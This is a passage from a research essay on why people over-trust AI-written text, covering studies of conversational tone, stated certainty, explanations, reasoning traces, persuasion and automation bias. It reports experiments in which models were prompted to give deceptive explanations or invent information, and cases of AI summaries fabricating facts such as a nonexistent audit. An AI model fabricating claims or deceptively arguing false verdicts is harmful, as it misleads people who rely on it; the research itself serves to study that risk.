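| No verification | No sign that checking was possible | Comparison group |
| Cue | A sign about checking, but no working check | Almost no change in trust |
| Required check | A button they had to click to go on | Lower credibility |
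| Optional check | A button they could click or skip | Lower credibility among those who clicked |

McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a button marked "check this information" that did nothing. Either way, it barely affected trust. Of the 122 people given the choice, 61 clicked the button and 61 moved on without checking.

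The required-check condition gives better evidence that checking lowers belief, because people in the optional condition chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more suspicious to begin with. Every claim that participants could check was false, so the experiment can show that checking reduced overreliance, but not whether it improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. It also can't show whether the conversational style affected that ability, because the style might have raised belief in true claims just as much.

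It is less clear why the friendly version was more credible. The published abstract attributes the effect to the "negative machine heuristic", a stereotype of machines as mechanical, unfeeling and incapable of subjective judgement. On this account, a chatty assistant weakens the stereotype, so people trust it more. The abstract adds that the conversational style did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective. In an earlier conference abstract on the same 477 people, Liao and Sundar named a different mechanism, social presence, which is roughly the impression of dealing with a person rather than a thing. The two explanations are related and could both be right, but the change in explanation is a reason to be more confident of the effect than of its cause.

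Neither explanation is about fluency. Greetings and a typing display make a chatbot seem more human without making its sentences smoother or better organised. If seeming human is what influenced people, the finding matters much more for health chatbots than for the foundation's one-page summaries, which have no such features.

Other experiments also suggest that people accept errors more easily when a chatbot has a human manner. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that a warm style made 199 people using a chatbot to search for information agree more often with its wrong answers. This is somewhat stronger evidence than the Radboud result, because agreement with a particular answer is closer to belief than a rating of the chatbot is, but it also concerns tone rather than fluency.

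Companies often give customer-service chatbots a human name and a portrait because customers like them better that way. Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Can you imagine?*, tested how customers react when such a chatbot hallucinates. Hallucinations lowered customers' satisfaction, but by less when the chatbot seemed human. The researchers had expected this because earlier work on algorithm aversion suggests that people forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's. Satisfaction is further from belief than any other measure here, since a customer may forgive a chatbot they like for inventing a refund policy while knowing that the policy is false.

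### Clearer but no more credible

Ease of reading does not by itself make text believable. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023), readers found some texts clearer than others but did not trust them more. The researchers took the openings of four Wikipedia articles, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, and had ChatGPT write entries of about the same length. Each of 606 people read two human texts and two AI texts, laid out to look like Wikipedia, ChatGPT or plain text. They answered comprehension questions to show they had read carefully, then rated each text.

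People found the AI texts clearer and more engaging, but no more competent or trustworthy. The layout made no measurable difference to credibility either, even when a text looked like a Wikipedia article.

The AI texts came from an early 2023 model, and newer models presumably write better. The study also compared good writing with only slightly clearer writing, since many people have edited Wikipedia's introductions to popular subjects. A larger difference in clarity might have affected trust. The researchers had checked the AI texts and found no major mistakes, so the study did not test whether clarity makes false statements more believable. It does show that readers can notice and enjoy clear writing without letting it affect whether they trust the text.

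Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay experiment suggests the opposite, since relayed texts gained credibility even when they had become less assertive. The texts had also lost details, so smoother wording is only one possible reason for the gain. Given this result and the rhyming sayings, wording more likely than not has a modest effect on credibility, but neither experiment tests whether smoother prose made readers believe a false claim in an AI's answer.

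### The case that people are not so easily fooled

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) present a broader objection in *Epistemic Vigilance*. If listeners believed whatever they were told, speakers would exploit them, listening would soon do more harm than good, and people would stop listening. Since human communication has survived, listeners must have ways of filtering what they hear. Sperber and colleagues say that people assess the source, asking whether a speaker is competent and means well, and the content, asking whether it fits with what they already believe.

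On this account, people can be vigilant even though they trust others most of the time. Pedestrians on a busy pavement don't study everyone who comes towards them, but they notice quickly when someone is about to walk into them. Similarly, a reader can take in a page with little effort and still stop at a claim that doesn't fit.

Mercier (2020), one of Sperber's co-authors, takes the argument further in *Not Born Yesterday*. Propaganda, advertising and election campaigns persuade far fewer people than their makers hope, and people who receive good advice tend to stick too closely to their own opinion. He argues that people usually err by believing too little of what others say. A defender of this position can readily explain the illusory truth effect, because Hasher and colleagues deliberately chose statements that students knew nothing about. The students also had no source to assess, so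 they could rely only on a faint feeling of familiarity. Such an experiment is weak evidence of how a nurse reads a dosage or how a lawyer reads about a case in her own field.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people AI-written answers that were genuine, slightly false or badly false. On average, people judged the genuine answers the most truthful and the badly false ones the least. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study of health advice in which people found nurses more credible than AI, but the advice itself often mattered more than who gave it. In another experiment, described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, OpenAI's GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory or similar belief that each participant held. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert", which many took to mean a person.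 Everyone got the same underlying arguments, adapted to their own belief, and their belief fell whether or not they recognised the AI as an AI, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than the label.

These findings rule out a strong version of premise 2, that polished wording can make people believe almost anything. They are less reassuring about the errors that models actually make. According to Dolan's headline, "intuitiveness" mattered most in health advice, and intuitive advice can be wrong. Nahar and colleagues' participants did worse as the falsehoods got smaller, as one would expect if people compare claims with what they know, because a small falsehood conflicts with less of that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' unaided readers did not distinguish fluent fabrications from accurate summaries.

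Knowledge doesn't always protect people either. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues used statements such as "A sari is the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots". People rated this statement as more true if they had seen it before, even if they knew that the skirt is called a kilt. They apparently didn't always use what they knew, so whether readers notice a false statement depends partly on whether something prompts them to use their knowledge.

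The audit sentence would pass both of Sperber's filters, since it contradicts nothing the officer knows and comes from a tool that has usually been right. Perhaps only an awkward or garbled phrase could have prompted her to look closer, and the page had none. Fluency may affect readers mainly by giving them no reason to stop. That would fit with both vigilance and the small effects in the laboratory, but the faint-font experiments are a reason for caution, since difficulty alone did not make those readers think harder. A garbled sentence might, because it suggests that the writer was careless, which faint print does not.

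She might also have believed the sentence without any prose around it. In *Right No Matter Why*, Bongard-Blanchy and Szolovits describe an experiment in which people judged whether health statements were true and then received advice from an AI. In the simplest version, people were told only that "the AI thinks" the statement is true or false, and more than half moved their assessment towards the AI's. The message was a bare verdict with no sign of doubt, and its wording was neither eloquent nor warm. If the officer trusts her tool as much, she would still reject the applicant even if the foundation cut the tool's summaries down to bare notes.

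## How stated confidence and explanations change what readers accept

An AI answer usually contains more than a conclusion. The foundation's tool could have written that an audit "definitely" found weak controls, given a reason for the claim, or listed the audit among a dozen other findings. Certainty words, explanations and large numbers of factual claims could each affect readers separately, although people often treat them all as part of fluency.

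In principle, any of these features could help the officer. If the tool wrote "definitely" only when it had good evidence, or gave weak reasons whenever a claim was false, she could use that to tell its true statements from its false ones. But a feature that raised her belief in true and false statements equally would not help her tell them apart.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

If someone's confidence is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they give a 70% chance of being right will be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen answer. Readers saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not that probability, and estimated the chance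 that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people judged 40 answers each.

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the distance between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Suppose a reader judges 100 answers. She gives 60 of them a 90% chance of being right, but only 36 (60%) are. She gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 20 (50%) are right. Her confidence is 30 points too high in the larger group and 10 points too high in the smaller one:

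calibration error = 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22

Good calibration isn't enough to catch errors. If a model is right 80% of the time, a reader who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has a calibration error of zero but can't tell which answers to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, which is the chance that someone is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Discrimination measures much the same ability as discernment, but it uses degrees of confidence instead of acceptance and rejection.

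The calibration gap is the difference between the model's calibration error and the readers'. The discrimination gap is the same comparison for discrimination.

| | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
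| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities contained much of the information they needed. With GPT-4o, the calibration gap almost disappeared, but the discrimination gap was the widest of the three models. Readers of GPT-4o's answers had roughly the right amount of confidence overall, but they were confident in wrong answers nearly as often as the other readers were.

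Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap as easily, because the models answered the same hard questions.

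The readers also had little relevant knowledge of their own. Across the study, they gave the model's answer to the exam questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version was a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence. This fits premise 2, that polish raises readers' confidence without helping them catch mistakes.

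### Certainty words and plain statements

Readers in the same experiment did respond to certainty words. Their confidence rose as the opening of the explanation changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". But the explanations also differed in content. To get doubtful explanations, the researchers asked the models to explain why they were unsure, and the models sometimes gave bad reasons for doubting good answers. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together, then questioned this because the carts might be moving in different directions.

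Relying on a model's certainty words makes sense only if the model is more accurate when it sounds more certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested this by having three models from 2024 answer the same exam questions in five languages and include an expression of certainty in each answer. GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate when it used strong expressions such as "I am 100% sure". The other two, both Llama models from Meta, were about equally accurate whether their wording was weak, moderate or strong. Certainty words can therefore help readers judge accuracy, but readers would have to know which model wrote them.

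Rathi and colleagues then measured how people react to these expressions. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs and gave them hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, in English and in French, German or Japanese. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The researchers combined the results into a single figure:

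overreliance risk = chance that people rely on a strongly worded answer × chance that such an answer is wrong

For GPT-4o in English and Japanese, this gives:

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on a strongly worded answer | 66.34% | 78.91% |
| A strongly worded answer is wrong | 11.26% | 14.85% |
| **Overreliance risk** | **7.47%** | **11.72%** |

People would rely on about 75 wrong answers out of every 1,000 strongly worded ones in English, and about 117 in Japanese. They would rely on 66% of the strongly worded answers that are wrong in English, and 79% in Japanese.

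Multiplying the two numbers assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. That had to be true in this experiment because participants never saw the answers, but readers who see the whole answer may reject some wrong ones, which would lower the real risk. The error rates also come from exam questions, while the reliance rates come from geography questions. The formula is more useful for comparing languages than for predicting how often people will be misled.

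It also leaves out hedged answers, which are common in Japanese. GPT-4o used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers, but this may protect Japanese speakers less than its frequency suggests, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. They presumably discounted the hedging because it is an ordinary part of polite Japanese.

Plain statements may be a bigger problem than strong ones. Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely express a degree of certainty unless asked, and that people rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on strongly worded ones. The audit sentence is a plain statement, so a rule against words like "definitely" wouldn't have changed it.

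Confident wording can also make people less likely to report mistakes, even when it doesn't persuade them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, along with a step-by-step explanation. They put errors into many of the explanations and varied the tone from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "without doubt". Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40%. A reader with a 50% chance of reporting an error under a neutral tone would have about a 38% chance under a confident one.

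Agreement with the AI's judgement and trust in it hardly changed, so measuring trust alone would have missed the effect. Some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms, because the estimate includes explanations that contain no errors.

### Explanations for wrong answers

An explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate 20 statements each, from 1 for "definitely false" to 5 for "definitely true". About half the participants rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. After each rating, an AI gave its own verdict, and participants could revise their ratings. For about half the participants, the AI also gave a reason.

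Half of the explanations were honest and half were "deceptive", meaning the researchers had prompted GPT-3, a much older model, to argue for the wrong verdict. An accidental error would have looked the same to the reader. The researchers also selected the most relevant and coherent explanations, so the experiment tested only the stronger false explanations.

The headline results in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025) are more useful than the trivia results. One of the published trivia examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. Among the 589 people who rated headlines, a wrong verdict alone had a larger effect on belief than adding an explanation did. The verdict raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points,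 and an explanation added another 0.3. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by about 1.7 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.7.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. Both papers' titles refer to this result, but it is weaker than it sounds because the researchers hadn't planned the comparison and measured how far ratings moved in either direction. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move only one point if the AI agrees, but three points if it disagrees. Deceptive explanations may have moved ratings more because honest ones often told people what they already thought.

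Newer models often show users a reasoning trace, the text a model produces on the way to its answer, though the largest AI companies usually show a summary instead. A trace can read like a person thinking through a problem, but it may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether traces and summaries help people spot wrong answers.

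They gave high-school graduates eight answers each to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew some maths and science but generally not enough to solve the problems. The AI was right on four of the eight, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment |
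|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Explanation for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by four. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47%, when people saw no explanation. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

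Going by the figures, traces seem to have helped people recognise right answers but not reject wrong ones. That is useful, but it wouldn't have helped the officer. People did better on wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

The study is therefore weak evidence that reasoning traces create false trust, and only slightly better evidence that they help. Palod and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people agree more with answers, whether right or wrong. Explanations can have that effect, but they don't always.

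### When an explanation gives the error away

An explanation gives readers more to check than a bare answer, and they sometimes find a mistake in it. In Danry's experiment, whether they did depended on whether the explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict must be true if the explanation is. "The charity has a large restricted fund, so its controls over it are weak" is invalid, because a charity can have a large fund and good controls. A reader can see that without knowing anything about the charity.

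Deceptive explanations for false headlines were 0.35 points less convincing when they were logically invalid. Explanations had added about that much to the effect of a verdict alone, so an invalid explanation may have been no more convincing than no explanation. For true headlines, however, the difference between valid and invalid explanations could have been due to chance, so people may be less critical of a bad argument against something true. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise logical errors.

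Park and colleagues compared three kinds of error. They asked each participant directly whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement with the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 16% | 4.2 |
| Missing step or fact | 39% | 4.0 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.5 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.4 |

Most readers caught contradictions and invented details in the AI's explanations, and agreed with it less when they were there. That counts against the researchers' broader claim that people agree with the AI if they like its verdict, regardless of flaws in its reasoning. Omissions were much harder to notice and barely reduced agreement. They were also the most common kind of error in the explanations that Park and colleagues collected from six AI models.

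Errors were easier to catch in this experiment than they would be at the foundation. Participants had the scenario and its picture in front of them, so they could compare an invented detail with the original, and the question about errors prompted them to look for one. The officer had no such prompt, and even the full application might not have helped her, since an applicant has no reason to mention an audit that never took place.

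Confusion can also be a useful warning. Palod's participants judged 67% of answers correctly when they found a full reasoning trace unhelpful, but only 56% when they found it helpful. They accepted 36% of the answers in the first case and 87% in the second. Some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. People rated the one-sided explanations, which a separate model had written afterwards to defend the answer, as the most helpful.

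So explanations tend to expose errors that readers can find with what they have in front of them, such as a contradiction, a conclusion that doesn't follow, or a detail that conflicts with a document they are reading. Explanations mostly just persuade when the reasoning is sound but starts from a false fact that readers can't check, or when it leaves out something they don't know to look for. For example, "The applicant's controls are weak, because a 2023 audit found them to be weak" is a good argument from an invented fact. If the tool had given this explanation, the officer could have read it very carefully and still found nothing wrong.

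### Large numbers of factual claims

A text with more facts takes more work to check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied how facts affect persuasion in conversations between 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

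Each model followed one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. That relationship is uncertain, partly because it is based on only eight instructions, but training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them make more factual claims.

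Models told to use facts made more claims, but those claims were often less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That works out to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with about two otherwise. Training a model to choose its most persuasive replies also lowered accuracy in some cases, though by only about two percentage points for the Llama models.

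Inaccuracy itself probably didn't persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But across all the conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion beyond adding to the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model asked for more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts adding inaccurate ones.

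The experiment measured political opinions, not whether people believed the facts. Someone might support a policy more because of the general argument while doubting half the statistics, and changing your mind on a political question isn't an error in the way that believing in a nonexistent audit is. The models were also used to persuade people, in conversations averaging nine minutes. A 200-word message written by a model changed opinions less than a conversation did.

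The foundation's summaries are short, and nobody has told the tool to argue for rejection. The average effect of one more claim is also a poor guide to the officer's decision, because the invented audit, one of about 20 statements on the page, was enough to decide the case.

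## Automation bias in cockpits, clinics and offices

By the 1990s, psychologists were studying how people follow bad advice from machines, first in aircraft cockpits and later in hospitals. Most of those machines showed a short message, raised an alert or suggested a category rather than writing prose, yet people still made mistakes by following them. This research is therefore better evidence for premise 3, that readers often act before they check, than for premise 2, which is about polish.

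Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. A commission error means following a wrong prompt without checking it against other evidence, or despite that evidence. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it. The grants officer makes a commission error if she rejects the applicant over the invented audit. She would make an omission error if the applicant really had failed an audit and she approved the grant because the summary didn't mention it.

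Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, which means monitoring an aid too little. Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis on prescribing software says complacency occurs when people have several tasks and neglect the automated one. Automation bias is an active preference for the aid's output when making a decision, and it can occur when there is only one task. A pilot who is too busy on the radio to look at the gauges is complacent, while one who sees a normal gauge next to a warning message and believes the message shows automation bias. Both pilots may press the same wrong button, so it is often hard to tell the cause from the mistake. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on both and concluded that they overlap, because both depend heavily on where people direct their attention.

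### Errors in a flight simulator

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

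| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Followed wrong instructions | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other events | 83.0 of 88 | 71.9 of 88 |
| Correct responses overall | 88.7 of 100 | 83.7 of 100 |

Students could have caught each wrong instruction by glancing at the right gauge or the map, but they followed almost two thirds of them, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. The missed events are stronger evidence that the aid caused the problem, because students without it faced the same six events and missed almost none.

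The aid still made students more accurate overall, but their average score of 88.7 was barely higher than the 88 they would have scored by following every recommendation. They made up for five or six of the aid's 12 mistakes, then lost about five points on events it had handled correctly.

The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it, which shows that trust and reliance are different. On average, they estimated that it was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. The more often students thought the aid was wrong, the fewer of its wrong instructions they followed, so doubt seems to have helped somewhat.

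Skitka then tried several remedies with another 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the display and worked through multiplication problems. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

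Crews who had the lesson about the two errors followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training. The lesson didn't help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce. Telling people that they must check, displaying "Verify" and adding a second person had no measurable effect on either error.

The result for pairs is relevant to any office that relies on a second signature. Across all the crews, people missed 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time. An improvement that large would very probably have shown up with 48 crews of each size, although a small one might not have. Arithmetic distracted the co-pilots, but a colleague who countersigns files usually has other work too.

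Students in a simulator may not take the job as seriously as pilots do. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays and tried to make some of them feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the results, they found that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot would probably feel accountable and also check more often.

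Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" evidence that hadn't been there. When they explained their decisions, they described the cues one would expect in such a situation, whether or not the simulator had shown them. If the grants officer justified her recommendation six months later, she might sincerely recall other signs of weak controls that weren't in the application.

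### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. They found that workload, task complexity, time pressure, experience with the task and trust in the aid all affected how much people over-relied on it. The effect of trust seems to depend on how people rate their own ability. Goddard describes research by Lee and Moray in which people were more likely to use automation, and to over-rely on it, when they trusted it more than themselves. A mediocre tool can therefore strongly influence someone who doubts her own ability.

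The position of advice also affects how much influence it has. In a study by Berner and colleagues that Goddard cites, doctors were swayed mostly by the diagnoses that a program displayed most prominently. A one-page summary on top of a thick application is also very prominent.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) points out that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so clinicians are less able to notice when it fails. Suppose one tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its users catch half of them, so 50 get through. A better tool makes only ten, but its users rarely check and catch just one, so nine get through. The second tool is far better overall, but each of its mistakes has a 90% chance of getting through, compared with 50% for the first tool, which is a serious problem if a single mistake can kill a patient.

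Expertise helps less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

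| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment used a fictitious tool with an unusually high error rate, so these figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists make mistakes at work. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of similar mistakes affecting patients, in which a computer had wrongly labelled heart recordings as atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

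The two large reviews seem to disagree about training. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which they found in novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. Goddard and colleagues list training among the things that can reduce it. Both can be true, since the students who learned about commission errors made about a third fewer of them than those with ordinary training, but still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

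The findings on accountability are harder to reconcile. Goddard and colleagues also list emphasising accountability as a way to reduce the bias, but doing so made no significant difference to the pilots. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which researchers stressed to participants that they were responsible for the final decision even though they had an AI tool, and this didn't help either. Giving people ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did help, perhaps because they could compare the separate ratings with the application. Judging from these results, reminding the grants officer that the decision is hers would probably achieve little.

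*Check the box!*, a study of how people select job applicants with an AI tool, found that the quality of their decisions depended on how intensively they verified the tool's output. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, however, describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people made a mistake even though they had called up enough information to recognise it. So a log showing that the officer had opened the full application would not establish that she had compared it with the summary.

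### People also reject good advice

Not everyone defers to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people who could earn money for accurate forecasts and had to choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. This appears to be because people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake.

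This reluctance can lead to worse forecasts. In a later paper, Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which didn't use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did use them made fewer forecasting errors.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency and named it algorithm appreciation. People in their experiments estimated quantities or predicted things such as the popularity of songs, then received advice. They gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

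These results are less contradictory than their names suggest. People often trust a tool when they know nothing about its record, but they are less willing to use it if they have seen it make mistakes or are confident in their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. An officer who can edit the AI's summary may be more willing to rely on it for the same reason, even if she leaves the false sentence unchanged.

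The flight-simulator results look like an exception, because students kept following an aid even though they believed it was wrong almost a fifth of the time. But while participants in the forecasting experiments deliberately chose between two forecasters, the students didn't choose whether to have the aid. Its messages appeared while they were busy steering, and acting on a message took less effort than checking it. People may be harshest on a machine when they are deciding whether to adopt it, and most compliant once its output is in front of them and they are busy with something else.

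An office could easily go through both. The grants officer has never caught a mistake in her tool's work, so she has had no reason to stop trusting it. If someone discovered the invented audit and it embarrassed the foundation, staff might refuse to use the tool at all, even if its summaries contained fewer errors than their own would. The number of complaints about the tool would then depend more on whether its mistakes became visible than on how many it made.

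### From alarms to paragraphs

The simplest difference between a cockpit alarm and an AI summary is that an alarm can have a known error rate, which helps people guard against its mistakes. Each instruction in Skitka's experiment was about 94% likely to be correct, and a student who knew that could decide how much checking was worthwhile. An average error rate is much less useful for a language model, because its accuracy varies with the topic and the question. The model might almost never get an applicant's address wrong but often make mistakes about the applicant's financial history.

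An alarm also signals one thing at a time, while a summary mixes true statements with false ones. Suppose the officer checks three of the 20 statements on the page, chosen at random, and one of the 20 is false. She has a 15% chance of picking the false one. The other 85% of the time, she finds three accurate statements and probably trusts the page more than before. Her added trust isn't irrational, but it makes her more likely to rely on the false statement.

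Checking also takes far more work for the officer. The student had to look at another part of the same screen, but the officer may have to search a long application or contact an auditor. At five minutes each, checking the 600 statements in her 30 summaries would take 50 hours. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies of how the complexity of checking affects automation bias. Earlier researchers had mostly connected the bias with people doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. This finding fits the officer's work much better than the cockpit research does, and it suggests that letting her work on one thing in a quiet room wouldn't solve the problem. They caution that few studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant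 against a control group.

Omission errors are also harder to notice in a summary. The students had other instruments that showed every event the aid missed. A reader who has only the summary has nothing to check it against, and a page of 20 accurate findings can easily look complete even if it leaves out the one that should have decided the case.

On the other hand, prose can give reasons, unlike a simple alarm, and Park and colleagues found that readers sometimes spot mistakes in those reasons. So we can't tell from the cockpit research alone whether prose strengthens or weakens automation bias. Finding out requires experiments with language models.

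### Doctors given faulty advice by ChatGPT

The closest test so far is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

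Three other physicians, who didn't know which group anyone was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

| | Unchanged advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the groups' reasoning scores on those cases would have differed by about 28 points. Physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, so the trial is good evidence that making AI advice optional does not make it harmless. The trial can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because all the physicians had taken it.

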